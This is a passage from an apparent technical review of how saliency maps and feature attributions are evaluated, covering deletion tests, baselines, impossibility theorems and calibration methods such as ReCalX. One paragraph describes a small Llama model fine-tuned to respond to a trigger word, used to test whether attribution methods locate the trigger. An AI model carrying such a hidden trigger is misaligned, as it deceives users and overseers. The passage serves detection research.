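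Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can respond to it either, so the lake should score low before and after randomisation. In residual networks, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past the randomised part. When the researchers randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. In an occlusion test of the same methods, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test.

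The result of a randomisation test can depend heavily on the measure of similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and recomputed the maps from SplitLRP, a relevance method. The rank correlation between old and new maps was about 1.00, so by this measure the maps had not changed, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves SSIM out of its randomisation test because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. A map that survives complete randomisation on a task where it ought to change is still suspect, but how much a map changes is a poor basis for ranking methods.

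### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests change the image but not the network. The version by Petsiuk and colleagues replaces pixels with a baseline in order of their score in the map, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A low area means that the pixels the network needed had the highest scores. The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high area is better.

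Suppose an image has four patches and the network gives its class a probability of 0.90. Removing the patches in the map's order lowers the probability to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so the area under the probability curve is 0.32. In the reverse order, the values are 0.85, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05, and the area is 0.66.

Two studies applied the same procedure to small convolutional networks and got opposite results. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained one to recognise 12 classes of healthy and diseased crops in *AgroVisNet*. Both teams tested Grad-CAM and a variant called Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, using a blurred copy of each image as the baseline, and compared both methods with removing pixels in random order.

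| Study | Deletion, two map types (lower is better) | Deletion, random order | Insertion, two map types (higher is better) | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language | 0.081 and 0.110 | 0.211 | 0.888 and 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Leaf disease | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.225 | 0.932 and 0.925 | 0.902 |

In the sign-language study, Grad-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM++ on both tests. The evidence for a sign is concentrated in the hand, and blurring the hand removes that evidence. Grad-CAM++ drew tighter maps around the fingers, which look more precise but were less faithful. When the researchers masked each image with its map, confidence fell by an average of 97% for Grad-CAM++ and 54% for Grad-CAM, which suggests that the network also uses parts of the hand outside the fingers.

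On the leaves, deleting the highlighted pixels first lowered the probability more slowly than deleting pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, in which the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it. Deleting one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible, while random deletion removes some of the evidence everywhere. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Random deletion also scatters blurred pixels across the image, and the network may lose confidence because this speckle is unfamiliar. Moving each map to a different part of the leaf would give a control with the same shape as the map and much less speckle than random deletion.

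Mandal and colleagues conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images. Their maps beat random order on insertion, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, and their argument is weaker because they preferred the test after seeing its result. The leaf maps also passed a weight-randomisation test, becoming nearly uniform when the weights of the last layers were scrambled. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned, but they are a poor guide to which pixels to delete.

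### Criteria that rank the same maps differently

For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores that apply the same idea to a selected set of words *R*. With *s* as the probability of the predicted class, Shanklin and colleagues define them as follows:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the network's prediction depended on the highlighted words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since a low score means those words alone keep the probability nearly as high as the full text does.

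Suppose a network gives the review "never dull, and I loved the cast" a 0.90 probability of being positive. "Loved" alone gets 0.90, and the review without it still gets 0.80. "Never" alone gets 0.50, but without it the review contains "dull", and the probability drops to 0.30:

| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "loved" | 0.00 | 0.10 |
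| "never" | 0.40 | 0.60 |

By sufficiency, "loved" is the more faithful explanation, and by comprehensiveness, "never" is.

A third criterion, infidelity, takes the size of the scores into account. It alters the input by a random amount *I*, uses the map *φ* to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

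In the two-part image used earlier to compare occlusion with Shapley values, removing part 1 lowers the output by 0.5, removing part 2 lowers it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. A map that scores the parts 5 and 3 ranks them correctly and does well on deletion, but the drops it predicts are ten times too large. A map that scores them 0.30 and 0.35 ranks them incorrectly and does worse on deletion, but its infidelity is far lower because its predicted drops are close to the actual ones.

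Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They do not regard this as measurement error. Each criterion tests a different claim, so the choice of criterion must depend on what the reader will take the explanation to mean. A doctor needs sufficiency to learn whether a shadow on a scan would have been enough for the diagnosis, and comprehensiveness to learn whether the diagnosis would change without it.

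Maps can also get similar scores and still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that the gradient map scored highest changed the network's next choice in about 47% to 52% of steps. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT came within two percentage points of the gradient on average, but the three methods emphasised different groups of inputs. Someone using the maps to learn what drives the routes would therefore get a different answer from each method, and could not use these scores to choose between them.

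### How the baseline decides which method wins

A deletion test must replace the deleted pixels with something, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement, or baseline, can determine which attribution method scores best. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 baselines, including single colours, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion rankings changed considerably between baselines, on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

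This happens because a deletion test favors methods that treat a missing feature the same way the test does, even in a linear model. If deleting a feature means setting it to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times its value. If deleting means adding random noise, the change depends only on the weight. In the earlier example of two investments, setting a holding to zero changes the result most for the $100,000 holding, but adding the same random sum to each changes it most for the holding that multiplies money by ten. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores. With added noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do.

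Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues consider this misleading. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of baseline, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, so maps score well mostly by quickly restoring something recognisable. For most of the baselines, the network confidently predicted a class even when the baseline covered the whole image, so deletion curves using those baselines do not end at "no evidence".

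Inpainting can put back the evidence these tests are meant to remove, a problem it also causes when used to compute maps. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but inpainting replaces it with more snow, so the predicted probability of a husky does not fall and the map gets a bad score.

As a remedy, they search for an image that brings the activations feeding a network's final layer to zero. This baseline removed more information than older ones while staying closer to the network's training data. But the search may not find the best such image, and it has to be repeated for every network.

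### Removing pixels and retraining

The drop in a deletion curve reflects both lost evidence and the missingness bias that blanked pixels cause. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the two. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, perhaps 30% of the image, with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered images. Blanked pixels are therefore part of the new network's training distribution. If its accuracy falls well below that of a network trained with random pixels removed, the map highlighted pixels that carried information about the class.

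Comparing five methods at four levels of removal with ROAR takes 20 training runs, not counting the random controls. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one. Suppose a network recognises ships only by the water around them, and a faithful map marks the water. Once the water is removed, the retrained network can learn to recognise hulls, so its accuracy barely falls. ROAR would then rate the map as no better than random, even though the map correctly showed what the original network used.

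Carter and colleagues trained a network on a random tenth of the pixels and found that photographs contain enough redundant information to make this a practical problem. The blanked area can also reveal the answer, because the new network can recognise a bird from the shape of the grey patch that replaced it.

An alternative that takes less computation is to retrain the network once with random parts of its images missing, as Jain and colleagues did with ResNet-50, and then use it to run deletion tests for every attribution method. Because the gaps are random, they contain no information about the class during training. However, the results may not hold for the original network.

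### Networks built to have a known answer

If a researcher sets the weights of a network by hand, the correct scores are known and no deletion curve is needed. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a collection of such networks, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time. For a network that computes a weighted sum, nearly every method they tried gave the right scores. Harder cases separated the methods:

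- **Conflicting features:** one input cancels the effect of another.
- **Interacting features:** a switch determines how much weight another input gets.
- **Meaningful zeros:** an input of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model.
- **Logical OR:** the output is true if any input is true.

The table gives the average squared error of each method's scores on the handcrafted networks, so lower is better.

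| Method | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

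Gradient times input fails on meaningful zeros, as it does on black pixels, because multiplying the gradient by a zero input gives zero. All the gradient-based methods fail on conflicting features because the features cancel and push a hidden neuron into the flat part of its ReLU, where the gradient is zero. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, but Kernel SHAP's error on conflicting features is more than eight times as large, so much of that error probably comes from its approximation.

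The benchmark also exposed a fault in the implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used library. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every logit. Softmax cancels this amount, so these inputs have no effect on the probabilities and should score zero. Captum's DeepLIFT gave them large scores, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the library applied when explaining probabilities instead of logits. With the step in the right place, the error was zero. A deletion test on photographs would be unlikely to locate this mistake.

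Lee and colleagues also trained networks whose behaviour they could largely control. They pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, 94% to 96% of a convolutional network's attribution fell on the shape. When some backgrounds went with particular shapes, the network learned to use the background, and the maps reflected this, with the share on the shape falling to between 50% and 53%.

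A test on text used a small Llama language model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Removing one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, Shapley sampling put 67% there, and Kernel SHAP put 14%. Integrated gradients put 4% there, possibly because it follows a straight line between two words and the points along the way have no meaning. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, every method put less than 8% of the attribution on the trigger.

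Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to large trained networks. To calculate the correct scores, they also had to choose a baseline to set inputs to, usually zero. A method that represents absent inputs differently can score worse for that reason alone.

### Testing scores for features inside a language model

Researchers can change a real language model's internal activity and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activity as a combination of many features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and computed SHAP scores for the probe's output.

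To measure each feature's real effect, the researchers increased its activity and recorded how far GPT-2's own logits shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score had a modest but statistically significant rank correlation with the size of its effect, at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect (towards "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither differed significantly from zero.

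SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better for the neural-network probe, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

Two aspects of the set-up may explain part of the shortfall. First, SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention measured GPT-2, and the probe may use features that GPT-2 does not use to choose between the two words. Second, averaging SHAP scores over many sentences makes them less accurate about direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activity and its average activity. These differences nearly cancel over many sentences, so the sign of the small remainder means little. The linear probe's plain weights did track direction, with a correlation of 0.410, and SHAP scores for single sentences did better on direction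 than the averages.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed, and found that attribution methods detected added evidence much better than removed evidence. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the methods picked out the features whose activity changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance.

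### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Direction can also be a problem in principle. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a reader can infer from a map about how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. Its theorems cover every method that has both completeness, described earlier, and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity requires that, if a network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

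Complete attribution methods can give the same score to an input in two networks that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose each network has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Network A outputs 0 up to *x* = 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Network B rises from 0 with a slope of 2 up to *x* = 1 and then falls with a slope of 1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method's scores must add up to this difference in output, so every such method gives the input a score of 1 in both networks. But increasing the input from 2 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with +1 for A and −1 for B. For complete methods that are also linear, the argument extends to networks that add up many such functions.

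Bilodeau and colleagues' general result concerns tests between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". They prove that no rule based on a complete and linear map can guarantee anything better than guessing across all the networks their assumptions allow. Someone who ignores the map and picks the second hypothesis with probability *p* is right with probability *p* when it is true and 1 − *p* when the first is true, so these two probabilities sum to one.

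The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The second is that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with many different piecewise linear shapes further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and the usual methods give correct answers for them.

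The result matters because researchers have already drawn conclusions from such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. If network B fell back to 0 at the input instead of 1, the input would score 0 even though the output was still changing steeply.

The theorem describes a worst case over all possible networks, which may not apply to the ones people train. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods also failed on average, both in a calculation for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients divides up the difference between an input and a baseline. The theorem shows that this division does not answer questions about small changes, but it does not show that the division is done badly. For questions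 about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network many times.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, though both methods meet its two properties. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the result when they read it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their recommendation that researchers report the baseline and other assumptions with every map still fits the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticises the axioms themselves, arguing that the usual ones tend to force methods towards similar scores.

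*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across several networks, and complete. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. For example, if two thermometers always agree, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must rank the thermometer its network relies on above the other, so the order changes between networks and the ranking is not stable. The theorem does not rule out a faithful map of one particular network.

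### Scores that depend on the network's own confidence

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency usually measure the change in the probability that the network gives its own answer, so any fault in that probability affects them too. Suppose there are two classes and the winning logit leads by 6, which gives a confidence of 0.998. Removing a patch halves the lead to 3, but confidence only falls to 0.953. Comprehensiveness is 0.045, as if the patch hardly mattered. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 changes neither the network's answers nor the map, but removing the same patch now lowers confidence from 0.953 to 0.818, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.135.

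Scaling can even change which map wins. Suppose two maps remove parts of this image in different orders, and the winning class's lead after each of two removals is as follows:

| Map | Lead after first removal | Lead after second removal | Average probability, *T* = 1 | Average probability, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Second map | 5 | −1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before scaling, the second map has the lower and therefore better average. After scaling, the first map does.

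Good calibration on intact images does not solve this, because most of a deletion curve comes from images with parts missing. High confidence also does not mean that the answer is right. The sign-language network made 40 errors on its test images, with an average confidence of 0.81 in the wrong sign. The leaf network made nine, with an average of 0.89. A deletion test on such an image can correctly give a map a good score for identifying the pixels behind a confident mistake.

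*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* counts how often a removal changes the predicted class. This count does not depend on temperature, because temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first. It is coarser, however, because it ignores removals that lower the predicted class's probability without changing the prediction. It is also still susceptible to missingness bias.

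## How miscalibrated confidence distorts a map

Temperature scaling can change a saliency map and the map's test scores without changing the network's weights or answers. Whether it does depends on which output the map explains and how the attribution method combines outputs.

### Maps made from gradients

Temperature scaling only rescales a logit's gradient map, so the map looks the same. The same is true of a logit's LRP map, because the LRP rules distribute the starting relevance in fixed proportions.

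A class's probability also depends on the logits of its rivals. Differentiating softmax at temperature *T* gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{p_c}{T}\sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

where the probabilities are the scaled ones. The bracket for each rival *k* is a map of what separates class *c* from that rival. The probability's map adds up these brackets, weighting each by the rival's probability. With two classes there is only one rival, so temperature changes the size of the scores and nothing else. With three or more, a higher temperature moves weight from likely rivals to unlikely ones, which can change the pattern.

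The three-class network from earlier gives eel 0.70, octopus 0.26 and stingray 0.04. At *T* = 2, these probabilities become 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. Suppose brightening patch A lowers the octopus logit at a rate of 1, brightening patch B lowers the stingray logit at a rate of 4, and neither affects any other logit. In the map of the eel probability, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.12. At *T* = 2, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.14, so B ranks first.

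*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same formula, without the temperature, for Grad-CAM maps before the step that sets negative totals to zero. It presents the subtraction as an advantage because a logit map for one class sometimes highlights regions that belong to another class, and subtracting the other class's map removes them.

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average the gradients of many images. When they are used to explain a probability, each image's gradient has its own multiplier, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* with two classes. Changing the temperature *T* changes the relative weight of each image, so the map's pattern can change even with two classes.

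Explaining logits avoids these effects, but maps of the logits can change even when the probabilities don't, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by adding the same term to every logit, one that depends on a corner of the last feature grid. The probabilities and their Grad-CAM maps stay the same, but the Grad-CAM maps of the logits become badly distorted.

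Papers disagree on whether attribution methods should explain logits or softmax probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, because its gradients can vanish when it explains a probability, and that integrated gradients may be more robust with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse for both families of methods in its tests. It also says that attribution methods often leave unclear which output they explain. When this is unclear, a reader can't tell whether miscalibration affects the map.

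### Maps made by removing parts

The two-part image used earlier shows how one faulty probability can reverse a map. The network outputs 0.1 with both parts hidden, 0.6 with only part 1 visible, 0.4 with only part 2 visible and 0.9 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3. Now suppose that of all the images that get 0.6 with only part 1 visible, just 35% belong to the class. A calibrated output would be 0.35, and the scores would be

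$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.35 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.4)\bigr] = 0.375$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.4 - 0.1) + (0.9 - 0.35)\bigr] = 0.425$$

Part 2 now ranks first. The output for the intact image was 0.9 throughout, so checking calibration on intact images would not have revealed the problem.

With two classes, no single temperature could make this correction, because it would have to push 0.6 below 0.4, and temperature scaling preserves the order of two-class probabilities. It also cannot change a two-class occlusion ranking, because each part's score depends on the probability for one masked image.

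Shapley values, LIME and RISE combine many masked images, and there a single temperature can change the ranking. With three parts, part 1's Shapley value minus part 2's is the average of two differences: part 1 alone against part 2 alone, and the same comparison with part 3 also visible. Suppose the class's logit leads its only rival by these amounts:

| Visible parts | Lead | Probability, *T* = 1 | Probability, *T* = 2 |
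|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Part 1 is ahead of part 2 by 0.06 at *T* = 1 and behind it by 0.05 at *T* = 2. Without temperature scaling, logit leads of 6 and 2 give similar probabilities, which hides most of what part 2 adds in the last row. A map of the logits puts part 2 ahead at both temperatures.

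The effects of a single temperature are therefore as follows:

| Method | Map of a logit | Map of a probability, two classes | Map of a probability, three or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rescaled | Rescaled | Pattern can change |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Rescaled | Pattern can change | Pattern can change |
| Occlusion | Rescaled | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
| Shapley values, LIME, RISE | Rescaled | Ranking can change | Ranking can change |

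### Early experiments on text and images

Wallace and colleagues suspected in 2018 that poorly calibrated confidence was distorting saliency maps of text. The usual method, leave-one-out, scores a word by how much confidence falls when the word is deleted. They measured the fall in conformity instead. To compute it, they passed every training text through the network and stored the activity at each layer. For a new text, they found the 75 most similar training texts at each layer and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class. Classifying by these neighbours was about as accurate as using softmax, with 86.6% against 86.7% for one network on film reviews.

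The conformity maps were sparser, highlighting an average of 3.65 words in reviews averaging 20 words, compared with 5.79 for confidence and 5.32 for the gradient. Wallace and colleagues also put "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive reviews, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 by confidence and 1.1 by gradient, so both methods usually ranked it as the most negative word or close to it. By conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

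These results are evidence of plausibility. The softmax network may have treated "terribly" as negative, in which case the confidence map described that network correctly. Conformity maps describe a different classifier, which votes by nearest neighbours. They were more useful for finding shortcuts in SNLI, the sentence-pair collection. Of 15 words known to give away the answer, conformity ranked 14 as more important than confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". In contradictions, for instance, the word "no" had an average rank of 2.53 by conformity and 5.74 by confidence.

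Wallace and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and saw no improvement. They had expected this, since a single temperature lowers confidence on both the full text and the shortened one. The film reviews have only two classes, and leave-one-out is occlusion applied to words, so by the arithmetic above no temperature could have changed the ranking of the words.

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, reached a more favourable conclusion for images. They compared maps before and after calibration for five pairs of networks and datasets, using 2,500 images from each dataset. Each dataset had 100 to 200 classes. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which multiplies the log-probabilities by a matrix and can change the predicted class. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.20 to 0.04.

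They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, a method that searches for a mask *m* by minimising

$$\lambda\,\lVert 1 - m\rVert_1 + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(m) + p_c(x \odot m)$$

The first term penalises hiding a lot of the image, the second penalises ragged masks, and the third is the probability that the search is meant to lower. Calibration changed the maps from all four methods. Those from Meaningful Perturbation and RISE changed most and gained most on the deletion test. Meaningful Perturbation's maps also became about ten times less fragmented, and much more stable when the researchers added faint noise to images. The quality of the gradient and integrated gradients maps changed little.

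In the most direct experiment, Scafarto and colleagues set the temperature by hand to a range of values and ran Meaningful Perturbation at each. For two networks on CIFAR-100, deletion scores were best near the temperature that calibrated the network. This links map quality to calibration more closely than comparing maps only before and after calibration could.

Another possible explanation is that temperature changes how the search balances the probability against its two penalties. An overconfident network's probability hardly moves when the search first hides something, so the penalties dominate. Their strengths, *λ* and *β*, stayed fixed and nobody had tuned them, so tuning them might have helped as much as changing the temperature. Scafarto and colleagues note that the method produces artifacts without careful tuning.

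The deletion test is also a questionable measure here because temperature changes its scores. The researchers divided each curve by its starting value to make the comparison fair, but this does not fully remove the effect. In the earlier example, where deleting a patch cuts a two-class lead from 6 to 3, the same map gives a normalised probability after deletion of 0.95 before scaling and 0.86 after it. They checked that random maps got similar curves with and without scaling, which is some reassurance but does not cover maps that rank the important pixels first.

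Early trials with Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT showed little effect, and Scafarto and colleagues left these methods out of the published comparison. The advice to calibrate before explaining is therefore supported mainly for two removal-based methods. Scafarto and colleagues also suggest that a good map should respond to calibration, and that this could serve as a sanity check. A logit map would fail this check by design, although it may describe the network's computation accurately.

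### How calibration error enters measured importance

Both early studies calibrated networks on intact inputs, if they calibrated at all. Decker and colleagues instead asked what happens when the probabilities for masked inputs are wrong. Since calibration belongs to a collection of inputs, they began with importance averaged over a dataset. They define the predictive power of a set of features *S* as the drop in average loss when *S* becomes visible:

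$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f_\emptyset(X), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f_S(X), Y)\bigr]$$

Here *f<sub>S</sub>* is the network's output with everything outside *S* masked, *f*<sub>∅</sub> is its output with everything masked, and *Y* is the true class. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With this loss, predictive power splits into three terms:

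$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S(X), Y)}_{\text{information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Baseline bias compares the true class frequencies with the output for a fully masked input. Information, *I*, measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the true class. Calibration error is the average divergence between the predicted probabilities and the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive those predictions.

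Suppose two classes are equally common and the network assigns each a probability of 0.5 with no input visible, so the baseline bias is zero. With only *S* visible, it answers with 0.99 confidence and is right 80% of the time. The information is 0.19 and the calibration error is 0.43, so the predictive power is −0.24. By this measure, showing *S* makes the network worse, even though it raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the network gave the same answers with 0.80 confidence, the calibration error would be zero and the predictive power would be 0.19.

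Calibration error can change how sets of features rank because it varies with what is masked, while baseline bias is the same for every *S* and leaves the ranking unchanged. The formula is exact when all fully masked inputs are identical, as when masking turns every image black. Fully blurred photographs still differ from one another, so the first term is only approximate for them.

Predictive power uses the true labels, so it measures how much a feature helps the network predict correctly. A feature that reliably leads the network to a wrong answer can strongly affect its computation and still have negative predictive power.

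### One temperature for each level of masking

If errors depend on how much of the input is missing, one temperature fitted on whole images is the wrong correction. ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, fits several:

1. Divide the range from nothing masked to everything masked into equal bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each bin, take 200 labelled examples and make 10 randomly masked copies of each, with the masked share inside the bin.
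3. Find the temperature that gives the true labels the highest probability overall on these 2,000 copies.
4. When computing a map, look up the temperature for the masked share of each altered input and apply it before softmax.

The method adds milliseconds to each explanation. Using more than 10 bins brought little further gain, and a few hundred labelled examples gave most of the benefit.

Decker and colleagues measured calibration error on at least 5,000 new examples per dataset. The table gives the largest error at any level of masking for four ImageNet classifiers. These errors are measured with the divergence defined above, so they are not comparable with ECE.

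| Network | Masking | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | Zeros | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | Zeros | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | Blur | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
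| SigLIP | Blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Ordinary temperature scaling worsened the vision transformer's calibration with either kind of masking and raised the maximum calibration error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. A likely reason is that some networks are underconfident on intact inputs, as Hekler and colleagues found for recent image classifiers. The fitted temperature then sharpens all probabilities, including those that were already too high for masked inputs. Calibration errors usually grew with the masked share, but ResNet50's were largest when little was masked, so no simple rule could replace the fitted temperatures.

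ReCalX lowered the maximum error in every test, though by only 7% in one, on a network predicting credit outcomes. It corrects overconfidence typical of a level of masking, but not errors specific to one part, which an average over a bin can hide. In the two-part example, both half-masked images would get the same temperature, so with two classes ReCalX could not reverse the order of 0.6 and 0.4 either.

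Better calibration is useful here only if it gives better maps. To test this on tabular data, Decker and colleagues ranked features by their average Shapley values over 1,000 examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the network. On the electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed on the four main datasets, removing the features that ReCalX ranked higher raised the loss more. The researchers report similar results for six more datasets and for LIME.

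This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features informative about the label, as the decomposition predicts. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a retrained network can use features that the original ignored. ReCalX also fits its temperatures to the true labels, which gives it an advantage in a test that measures information about those labels.

Decker and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which is how much a map changes when the input changes very slightly. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and three methods. Average sensitivity with zero masking, before and after ReCalX, was:

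| Network | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation (occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.349 → 1.190 | 1.434 → 1.364 | 0.965 → 0.825 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.174 → 0.952 | 1.465 → 1.125 | 0.716 → 0.602 |
| Vision transformer | 1.498 → 1.155 | 1.399 → 1.279 | 1.041 → 0.880 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 → 0.963 | 1.434 → 1.222 | 1.140 → 0.922 |

Average and maximum sensitivity also fell with blurring, but often only slightly. In one case the maximum fell by just 0.001, and for the vision transformer with Kernel SHAP, the average fell from 1.631 to 1.571. Miscalibration thus accounts for some of the instability of these maps, but most of it remains after blurring. A map can also easily be stable without being faithful, since one that never changed would have a sensitivity of zero.

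A shorter paper on the same method, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), tested the plausibility of the maps by comparing them with records of which regions people consider important. For Shapley values on DenseNet, the method raised the rank correlation from 0.164 to 0.240. It slightly raised the share of positive scores inside the box around the object, from 36.2% to 38.2%.

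### What the theory guarantees for one map

Decker and colleagues also offer a bound for individual explanations. Let *φ* be the map of an input with *d* features, and *φ*\* the map the network would give if it were perfectly calibrated under every masking. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

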